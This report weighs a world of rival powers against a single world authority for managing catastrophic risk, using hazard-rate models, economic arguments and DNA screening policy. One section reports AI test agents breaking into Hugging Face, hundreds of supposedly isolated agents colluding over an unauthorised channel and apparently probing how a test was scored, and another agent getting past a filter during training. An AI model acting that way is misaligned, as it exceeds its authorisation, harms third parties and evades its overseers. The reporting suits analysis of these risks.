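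They conclude that people would have to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", keeping it from ever turning into a disaster. A fallibilist should be uneasy about any plan that has to work forever, because even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. They give no probabilities, but safeguards with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

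Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of failure. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Only a strict loss necessarily ends error correction, so a society could fail many times at the lower levels and still learn from each failure.

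Most of their practical advice would suit a world of independent organisations. They recommend asking whether the setting is dangerous, what the system could do with each tool, and whether it needs all its permissions. A hospital, for instance, might let an AI read patients' records but not change their prescriptions. Each hospital could do this for itself, without a world authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that advanced AI must lead to such a precarious condition. They expect people and organisations to remain in control of it, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In biology, for example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Such measures spread protection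 across many institutions, whereas a policy of keeping advanced AI out of everyone else's hands depends on a single barrier that a cheap method of training models could break.

They also worry about what governments would do to maintain the barrier. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. In the United States, the first draft of a 1995 bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The government also restricted encryption because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Those restrictions would have weakened a technology that online banking now depends on, but courts and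 officials eventually rolled them back. A single world authority that had made the same mistake might have found it easier to keep the restrictions.

Resilience also has a practical weakness, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It needs many separate bodies to spend money and work together, and they call the American government's record on this underwhelming. *AI as Normal Technology*, an undated presentation by Narayanan, summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In a later essay, he and Kapoor are noticeably less optimistic about that work. Their case is strongest if AI's failures remain bounded, but the possibility of a strict failure strengthens the case for permanent prevention.

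### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested some of these arguments on a small scale. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It said so publicly the next day, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*.

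OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that the company had asked the models to pursue "advanced exploitation" and made them less likely to refuse. Shah's *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (2026) adds that analysts partly blamed OpenAI for not fully isolating the test. The incident therefore involved both a failure by OpenAI and models that went beyond what it had authorised by attacking Hugging Face.

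On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

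All five conditions for error correction held. Everyone survived, the damage was limited, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, investigators traced it to its cause, and OpenAI could stop its own agents. Independence helped because Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to announce that it had been attacked. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked for complete records that independent researchers could examine, and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." If one organisation had owned both companies, it might have investigated just as well, but it could more easily have kept the findings secret.

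But the outsiders had limited power. Delangue had to ask OpenAI for its records because he couldn't take them himself. The case also doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control, or had aimed at something more dangerous than a test's scoring system.

The attack is also a reason not to count copies of an AI as independent checks on one another. The agents were supposed to be separate, but they found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them cooperated in the attack. The other 500 or so did not join in, so even similar systems don't always behave alike. Still, a developer could not rely on its agents to restrain one another, which gives some support to Finnveden's fear that rival AIs might combine against people.

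OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had a similar failure, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A fallibilist would hope that OpenAI's public mistake had led Anthropic to look for its own, but the dates alone do not prove this. The two cases show that competing developers can make similar mistakes at about the same time.

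### Pauses by competing developers

Both companies slowed down afterwards, so competition does not always overwhelm caution. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

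These pauses did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

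When a company gives up a planned release while its competitors continue, that is good evidence that racing is not inevitable. Public criticism and the prospect of regulation may have helped, since customers and politicians had seen what went wrong. But the companies largely decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. A developer with less to lose from bad publicity, or closer to overtaking the leader, might have decided differently. Similar problems also returned within weeks, which suggests that the first corrections were incomplete, and people can live with incomplete corrections only while each failure does little damage.

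### Attackers and defenders in computer security

One successful intrusion cannot show whether AI now helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders who stop an attack often have no reason to announce it, so the public hears more about attacks that succeed. Nobody seems to have directly measured which side benefits more overall.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw hope from earlier tools that search software for flaws automatically. For years these tools have searched at a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited greatly because they had better access to the systems they were protecting. But for a while during the transition, defenders were so far behind that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

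Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers could use AI to find a program's flaws before releasing it. In the short run, he says, if only an attacker had a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, the attacker would find many. His evidence includes a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, but the trend comes from a survey compiled by an AI tool and assumes that developers use top-quality security techniques. Many organisations run old programs that nobody has checked so carefully.

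A patch protects only those who install it. Suppose a school takes 90 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 60 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, so the school is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the school is exposed for 89 days. A bank that installs the patch within a week was safe before and is now exposed for up to six days. The same AI could therefore make little difference to a rich company but a large difference to a school, unless it also helps the school install patches faster.

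Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses test and repair their systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, Delangue similarly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to defend the Hugging Face community. Giving defenders access to a powerful model before everyone else would also help, but only if they had time to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and some hospitals take longer than that to replace a computer.

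## When each risk is the greater one

A world of independent rivals runs some risk of destroying itself every year. A world authority would run most of its risk at the start, when people set it up without knowing how it will govern. So which is safer depends partly on how far ahead people look. To illustrate this, this report uses a simple model of its own with invented numbers.

### A yearly risk and an initial one

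Let h be the hazard rate of the plural world, which the many-actors formula is one way of estimating. If h never changes, the plural world survives T years with probability

(1 − h)ᵀ.

The single authority can fail in three ways. The attempt to create it may cause a catastrophe, such as a war against countries that refuse to join, with probability t. It may govern badly and permanently, with probability q. And in any year it may miss an attack or cause an accident that ends civilization, with probability r. People do well under it for T years with probability

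(1 − t)(1 − q)(1 − r)ᵀ.

Suppose t is 5 per cent, q is 30 per cent and r is 0.01 per cent. (Caplan guessed that a world that ends up with one country has a 25 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian government.) The authority then starts with only a 66.5 per cent chance of doing well, but that chance hardly declines afterwards. The plural world starts at 100 per cent, but its chance keeps falling. The single authority becomes the safer choice after about 450 years if h is 0.1 per cent, and after about 41 years if h is 1 per cent.

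When each year's risk is small, the comparison depends only on the total risk over the years. With these figures, the authority is the better choice once the plural world's total exceeds the authority's by about 0.41, which is −ln(0.95 × 0.7). A difference of roughly 1 per cent a year adds up to that in 41 years.

Published estimates mostly fall between the two values of h. Thorstad (2022) collects several in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years comes to about 0.18 per cent a year, and at that rate the authority becomes safer after about 240 years. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, or about 0.23 per cent a year. But Ord's figure is not purely an estimate of h, because he also counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and a single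 authority might make that more likely. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* describes this scenario, his "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime makes resistance impossible.

### If the hazard falls

A constant hazard is a strong assumption, since people may learn to protect themselves. Suppose h halves every 50 years. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.07. The plural world then has about a 93 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and the single authority's chance of survival is always lower. If h starts at 1 per cent, the plural world's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 49 per cent.

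| Chance of doing well for | 25 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | 66% | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| Plural world, h stays at 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Plural world, h stays at 1% | 78% | 37% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Plural world, h halves from 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Plural world, h halves from 1% | 81% | 58% | 49% | 49% |

The comparison is unfair if the hazard falls in only one of the two worlds. If the authority's hazard also halves every 50 years, its chance of doing well settles at about 66 per cent. That is still higher than the chance for a plural world whose hazard starts at 1 per cent, but lower than for one whose hazard starts at 0.1 per cent. The chances are equal if the plural world's hazard starts at about 0.6 per cent.

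Which choice is safer therefore depends on whether the hazard falls, and how quickly. If it starts at 1 per cent a year, it would have to halve about every 29 years for the plural world to remain safer than the authority. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, halving every 300 years would be enough. If it doubled every 50 years from 0.1 per cent, the authority would become the safer choice after about 140 years, rather than 450 with a constant hazard.

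### Why a richer world might be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. They start from the same arithmetic. Civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard declines fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. Halting technology at its present level would leave the hazard constant, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. Each year might be less dangerous than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, they would presumably fail to survive one of the standoffs eventually.

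If danger depends on the level of technology, faster progress also means fewer years at each dangerous level. A stage that carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds about 10 percentage points to the total risk if it lasts 50 years, and about 5 if it lasts 25.

This alone gives no reason to think that later stages will be safer. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

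k · Aᵅ · xᵝ,

where k is a constant and β is larger than α, which is positive. New technology raises the hazard, but the planner can more than offset this by spending everything it adds to output on safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them and the planner accepts the danger. Once they are rich, it is worth much less, and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. The planner then gives up more and more of the extra output, so the hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, by analogy with a curve that some economists see in pollution.

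The hazard falls fast enough only if doubling consumption cuts the value people get from an extra pound by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does. If it did not, even a perfect planner could not prevent an eventual catastrophe.

In their simulation, which begins in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. Civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. The imaginary authority starts with a 66.5 per cent chance, so on these figures the choice would be close. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some parameters to produce a hazard of 0.1 per cent and a clear peak, so the simulation is also an illustration.

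Their result is weaker for dangers like those in Bostrom's urn. If each new technology brings its own danger when it is introduced, regardless of how many others appear at the same time, faster progress only brings the same risks forward. Stopping would then be the safest course. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply that stopping is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares an early form of their model with one by the economist Charles Jones, in which growth does no harm in itself but competes with safety for inventors' time. On that view, moving inventors into safety work would do more good than speeding everything up.

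### One planner or two hundred countries

The planner makes it hard to use this model to defend pluralism, because a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world already has much of the power of a single authority. Rival countries would be slower to act than the planner.

Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's population counts only the losses to its own citizens. It would then value safety a twentieth as much as the planner does. By a rough calculation using the simulation's parameters, it would begin to take precautions about a century later than the planner would, when the hazard would be about seven times higher. Growth would still make the country more cautious eventually, but perhaps too late.

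Countries may also want dangerous technology for reasons that wealth does not weaken. A participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and risky inventions no matter how much people consume. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also allows that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling, and that the necessary precautions might never be taken if a transformative AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous.

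Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy. In their example of what can happen without it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technological progress, and faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged in his original 2020 paper that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if a larger economy was much more dangerous and research quickly became less productive.

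Rivals sometimes cooperate on safety, as they did to eradicate smallpox and protect the ozone layer. The precise shape of the curve matters less than how closely rivals can approach the planner's policy without becoming one authority.

### Thorstad on the time of perils

Thorstad is sceptical that the hazard will fall. He uses the name *time of perils hypothesis* for the view that existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop to a low level. Its proponents usually think the present is dangerous because technology has become so destructive. But future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the danger should grow. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage the danger.

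Thorstad finds the usual explanations for why the risk would fall inadequate. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Others hope that settlements on other planets will protect the species. These would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a machine able to take control of the Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

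He thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for a fall, but he objected that an early version treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared catastrophes come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model ties the hazard to technology, and they believe it withstands his criticism. It avoids that objection but not his other one, that safety is a *global public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so countries will tend to provide too little.

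Thorstad asks how much preventing a catastrophe is worth, but his arithmetic also bears on how long an authority would have to last. If each century carries the same risk R and is worth the same amount, the expected value of the future is (1 − R)/R centuries. If R is 20 per cent, that is four centuries. Preventing a catastrophe now adds little value if another is likely soon afterwards. An institution that cut the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would raise the expected value to 49 centuries, but it would have to keep working for thousands of years.

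The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18, when the risk later falls to 0.01 per cent a century. The reduction is worth about 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but about three if it lasts twenty.

This creates a problem for supporters of a permanent authority. If the dangerous period is short, a temporary authority could protect people until it ends, and permanent rule would be unnecessary. If the period never ends, only a permanent authority could help, and it would have to be extraordinarily reliable. At a remaining hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, even an authority that always governed well would have only about a 37 per cent chance of preserving civilization for ten thousand years. A temporary authority may also refuse to give up power,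 which is one of the risks included in q.

Thorstad also doubts that uniting the world would reduce the risk enough. Several nations have at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so merging all nations would multiply the number of people their governments represent by at most twenty. He argues that this would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. In the model above, a twentyfold reduction in the hazard, from 1 per cent a year to 0.05 per cent, would be ample, since the authority would become the safer choice after about 43 years instead of 41.

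However, his argument is about how much a government cares, and a single authority might also end arms races that no country wanted. He leaves aside the possibility that an AI-enabled authority could manage the risks for everyone, because it raises questions too difficult for one paper.

### Changing the other assumptions

*Misrule may end.* If half of the authorities that misrule eventually reformed, q would fall from 30 per cent to 15. The single authority would become the safer choice after about 240 years with a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent, and after about 21 years with 1 per cent. The figures are the same if misrule always lasts but life under it is half as good as under a decent government.

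*Misrule may be worse than extinction.* Suppose permanent misrule is as bad as a good future is good, with extinction counted as zero. The authority is then the better choice only after about 1,100 years if h is 0.1 per cent, or 97 years if h is 1 per cent. If misrule is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a good future is good, certain extinction is better than gambling on the authority.

*A good authority may go wrong later.* In the model, people discover any misrule at the start, but a faction could take over after centuries of good government. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent a year, the authority never overtakes a plural world with a hazard of 0.1 per cent. If the plural world's hazard is 1 per cent, the authority still overtakes it, only after about 46 years instead of 41. Safeguards against later capture therefore matter most where the case for an authority is already weak.

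*Rivalry can also end in tyranny.* One rival may conquer the rest or use AI to seize power. If a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of this is added to a terminal hazard of 0.1 per cent, the two risks cross after about 290 years instead of 450. A democratic authority might then serve partly to protect against a worse one, as Bostrom suggested to Caplan.

*An authority may leave much of the danger in place.* Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises people who ignore the background risk that remains after they have dealt with one threat. Suppose half of a 1 per cent hazard comes from accidents that an authority would be just as likely to cause. The authority would still become the safer choice after about 81 years. But the chance of doing well under it for 500 years would be only about 5 per cent, so people would have accepted a 30 per cent risk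 of misrule in return for very little.

*Some catastrophes leave survivors who recover.* If only one devastating event in ten is terminal, a 1 per cent yearly chance of devastation means an h of 0.1 per cent. A single authority then becomes safer after about 450 years rather than 41. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that put the chance of the superpowers avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent. Over about 45 years of the Cold War, that would mean a risk of more than 1.5 per cent a year, but most such wars would probably have left people able to rebuild. But a world devastated about once a century would be a terrible place to live, and its people might reasonably accept more central control for that reason alone.

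*Nobody knows h.* Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, and constant in either case. The authority then becomes the safer choice after about 90 years. Using the average hazard of 0.55 per cent would give 75 years, which favours the authority too soon. Survival is weak evidence that h is low. Eighty years without a terminal catastrophe are about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, but only survivors can collect this evidence, and past luck with nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the risk from a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

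### The value of waiting

People in a plural world can usually decide to centralise power later, but people under a permanent authority cannot go back. That difference is a reason to wait if people may learn more about the hazard in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

Suppose there is an even chance that the world is friendly, with a hazard that starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, or dangerous, with a hazard that stays at 1 per cent. Suppose also that people will find out which in 20 years. Leaving aside the authority's own small yearly hazard, they have three options:

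- If they centralise now, their chance of a good long-run future is 66.5 per cent.
- If they never centralise, it is about 47 per cent, because they survive only if the world is friendly.
- If they wait 20 years and centralise only if the world is dangerous, it is about 74 per cent.

During those 20 years of waiting, a dangerous world has about an 18 per cent chance of destroying itself. But in a friendly world, waiting avoids the large risk of misrule. In this example, waiting remains the best choice as long as the answer arrives within about 50 years.

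The calculation assumes that people learn whether the world is dangerous early enough to prevent the disaster. If they find out only when someone releases a weapon that kills everybody, waiting is no better than never centralising. With a delay of 20 years, people in a dangerous world would need to get a timely warning roughly three times out of four for waiting to be the better choice, and Bostrom's timing argument is that they might not get one.

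Waiting may also make centralising harder, as happened when nuclear weapons spread, or easier, if a disaster in one region persuades governments to cooperate.

The amount of warning to expect depends on the danger. Scientists had at least a decade's warning of mirror life, but an AI system that hid its abilities until it could win might give none. Research that gives earlier warning makes waiting more valuable, as does anything that helps people respond faster. Both would help even if nobody ever set up a world authority.

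### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Deutsch would call nearly every number in these calculations prophecy. He told Walker that past frequencies usually mislead, especially when something important depends on them. Frequencies are a good guide to a shuffled pack of cards because people understand how shuffling works, but nobody understands the history of civilization that way.

He also contrasts static societies with dynamic ones. In an empire where nothing changes, people can predict which diseases their great-great-grandchildren will have, as long as the empire survives. In a society that keeps making discoveries, people can predict little about how their descendants will live, even if they assume the society survives. Projecting a hazard of 0.1 per cent for 450 years therefore means prophesying what people will fail to discover, just as projecting one that halves every 50 years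 means prophesying what they will learn.

That is a good reason not to read 450 years as a forecast. The model is more modestly useful for checking which beliefs are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the true hazard. Someone who thinks the hazard is low and falling cannot consistently support a permanent authority with a 30 per cent chance of misrule as the safer choice. Someone who expects a constant hazard of 1 per cent cannot consistently oppose that authority on grounds of survival alone, unless they think misrule is much more likely or much worse than the model assumes.

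The objection also applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the probability of a terminal weapon, nobody can estimate the probability of permanent misrule either. People still have to choose, and keeping the present arrangement is one of the choices.

Deutsch would have them choose by criticising explanations. A claim that the urn probably contains something terrible gives critics little to examine, whereas the warning about mirror bacteria gave other biologists specific reasoning to check. Caplan's account of how tyrannies end can be criticised in the same way. A fallibilist could insist that nobody take an irreversible step without an explanation that has survived such criticism. But this rule gives no protection against a danger that nobody can explain until it happens, which is the kind Bostrom worries about most.

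But Deutsch is willing to prepare for a danger of unknown probability when preparing means learning more and leaves people free to change their minds. He told Walker that people should develop the knowledge to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships, in case an asteroid arrives from an unexpected direction.

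## Limited controls that keep rivals in place

Deutsch's spaceships would protect people from an asteroid without giving anyone power over anyone else. Protection from other people's weapons usually restricts freedom more, though it can restrict it far less than a Panopticon would. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin in the fields where black balls seem most likely, with partial measures such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking who buys biological supplies. He warns that these measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

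Bostrom's argument supports controls only for stopping acts that nearly everyone condemns and for settling the gravest disputes between states. It covers stopping someone from releasing a plague, but not stopping someone from publishing an unpopular theory about plagues. It restricts the purposes of the controls but not their methods, since Bostrom says the capacity he describes need not rely on fully legitimate means. A fallibilist therefore still has to ask who would hold such a power and how others could take it back.

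### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes and posts the molecule. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers such as his own company screen these orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

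Screening reduces the Type-1 danger by making it harder for a small group to build a dangerous pathogen. It also leaves power divided, because competing companies do the checking and don't need to know about their customers' politics or private lives. But competition also weakens screening, which costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack calls the industry's voluntary system largely "an honor system" and wants the government to make screening compulsory.

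The American government has done this only in part. A May 2025 executive order required the White House science office to add enforcement to a 2024 screening framework, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a national policy that requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on a report in *Science*. Suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

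Three American scientists welcomed the policy or the need for screening, but they also pointed out gaps:

- Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it covers only federally funded researchers, and only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so an attacker might divide an order among several suppliers.
- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and only to new synthesisers. Owners of older machines may keep them, and biologists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA at all.
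- Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the agency responsible for the technical work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would get enough money to do it in time.

A bill in Congress would close the first of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States. Auditors would send suppliers fake dangerous orders at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages. Congress had not passed such a law when the November policy appeared, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged it to. Gammack says a Californian bill would set similar rules there.

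Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, as Hopkins (2026) discusses in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. A rule can become almost global this way without a world government. Such a rule gives one large country a good deal of influence over biology in other countries, though a supplier with no American customers could ignore it.

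### How much screening would catch

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds a target that 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those recognised a particular dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time. If ten attackers each tried once, the chance that all failed would be about 4 per cent.

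That would be a great improvement against a danger that requires many attackers, but a poor defence against one that requires only a single success. Monrad and colleagues also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through, since anyone who knew could order from them. For a fallibilist, the problem is that secrecy about weak suppliers also hides them from critics. Auditors could partly solve this by testing every supplier in private, if somebody else checked the auditors.

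Screening also has to keep up with advances in biotechnology. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without resembling anything in the databases. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the American standard was due to change on 13 October to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not published its promised guidance on how to do this.

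A screening system could grow by adding to the list of forbidden sequences or by reducing the number of suppliers. The Senate bill includes a fast procedure for adding sequences provisionally. That makes sense if a new danger appears, but it could also stop a biologist from showing that a sequence is harmless. To reduce the number of suppliers, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesiser. This would be easier to police, but those companies and their regulator would then decide who could do much of modern biology.

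### Building the defence first

Bostrom's differential technological development, which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, does not depend on a bottleneck like the DNA trade. It could help even if people were bound to invent everything eventually, because the order of inventions would still matter. Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it fifteen, leaving people exposed for five years. Doubling the speed of all research would halve the gap. Slowing work on the weapon by a fifth and speeding up work on the defence by a fifth would close it, because both would arrive after twelve and a half years.

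Bostrom's examples of protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks, improving air filters and finding hidden weapons programmes. He also wants funders and ethics committees to ask whether a study's findings would make attacks easier for less skilled people. These measures suit a world with many independent centres of power, because each funder, laboratory or government can act without waiting for the others.

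Buterin calls his version *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He prefers protective technology that people can use without depending on a central power, whereas Bostrom's principle does not specify who should control it. For example, a school can run its own air filters, but only a government could run a missile shield. A government that felt safe behind such a shield might also be more willing to attack its neighbours.

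Nielsen thinks the two proposals overlap a good deal and that both lack a way to make protective work profitable. A filter in a railway station protects thousands of people who paid nothing for it, so companies will sell too few. He suggests new ways of financing such goods, and taxes on technologies that harm others, perhaps including dangerous AI. A tax on AI would be hard to set, because a dangerous model may also do a lot of good and its worst harms may lie in the future.

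A more basic doubt is whether the defence can win at all. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, including biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. Bostrom accepts that in such cases developing technologies in the right order only buys time.

Speeding up defences gives nobody much power to stop anyone else, but slowing dangerous work does, because a laboratory that one funder turns down can go to another unless a ban covers them all. Somebody would have to decide which technologies count as protective, and asteroid deflection shows how hard that can be. Nielsen is also "extremely uneasy" that answering every technological danger with more technology transfers power to the people who design and build it.

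### Monitoring that reveals one thing

A sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. Researchers working on *structured transparency* try to do the same with data, so that people can answer one question without seeing all the data behind it. In a 2020 paper, Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out several requirements. The data should stay hidden while a computer processes it, the answer should reveal nothing extra, and people should be able to verify both the data and the answer. Someone must also decide who may ask which questions.

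As a small example, the Senate bill would have suppliers submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy. The system could then detect when someone had split a dangerous sequence among several companies, none of which saw enough of it to be alarmed. This would address Esvelt's objection about divided orders, at least for participating suppliers.

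Nielsen asks whether monitoring of this kind could go much further. He calls the aim *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He hasn't designed such a system, and he suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world. But he finds it curious that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, and seems to have done comparatively little harm with that knowledge.

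Nielsen is encouraged that past surveillance was so badly designed, because designers could fix its faults. Outsiders seldom supervised it, its operators rarely shared the work with people who had different motives, and they had no competitors. But he also says that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which is what worries a fallibilist. Rival companies could run separate detectors, but if missing one attacker is enough for a weapon to be used, somebody will want to combine all their data.

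Dividing the key to such a system among several bodies makes the system harder to abuse, but can also make it fail in an emergency. Suppose seven independent bodies each hold a part of the key, and five must agree before anyone can identify a suspect. If a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each body, the chance of controlling at least five is about one in 5,700. But if each body also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the search would fail about one time in 39. If only three bodies had to agree, the two risks would be reversed. Requiring four would make each risk about one in 370.

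More bodies would lower both risks as long as they stayed independent, but a leader who appointed all their members could control them together. Since the computers would already be collecting the data, a government could extend the system by changing what it searched for. It might start with pathogens, then add drugs, then the organisers of a strike. Publishing the search criteria would let critics notice such changes, but it would also tell attackers what to avoid.

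### Inspectors with one task

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much less powerful than the authority Baruch proposed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency's inspectors verify what they do with nuclear material. Inspectors measure stocks, put seals and cameras on equipment, and take samples. If something is wrong, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no soldiers and cannot punish anybody.

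The agency has had successes. After South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and then dismantled them, inspectors examined its records and factories and found no sign that it had kept any. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. If each country had a 0.1 per cent chance of committing a terminal act each year, which is an invented figure, 25 nuclear states would produce a risk of about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 0.9 per cent for nine. The agency deserves only part of the credit, since alliances, cost and American pressure also persuaded countries to do without the bomb.

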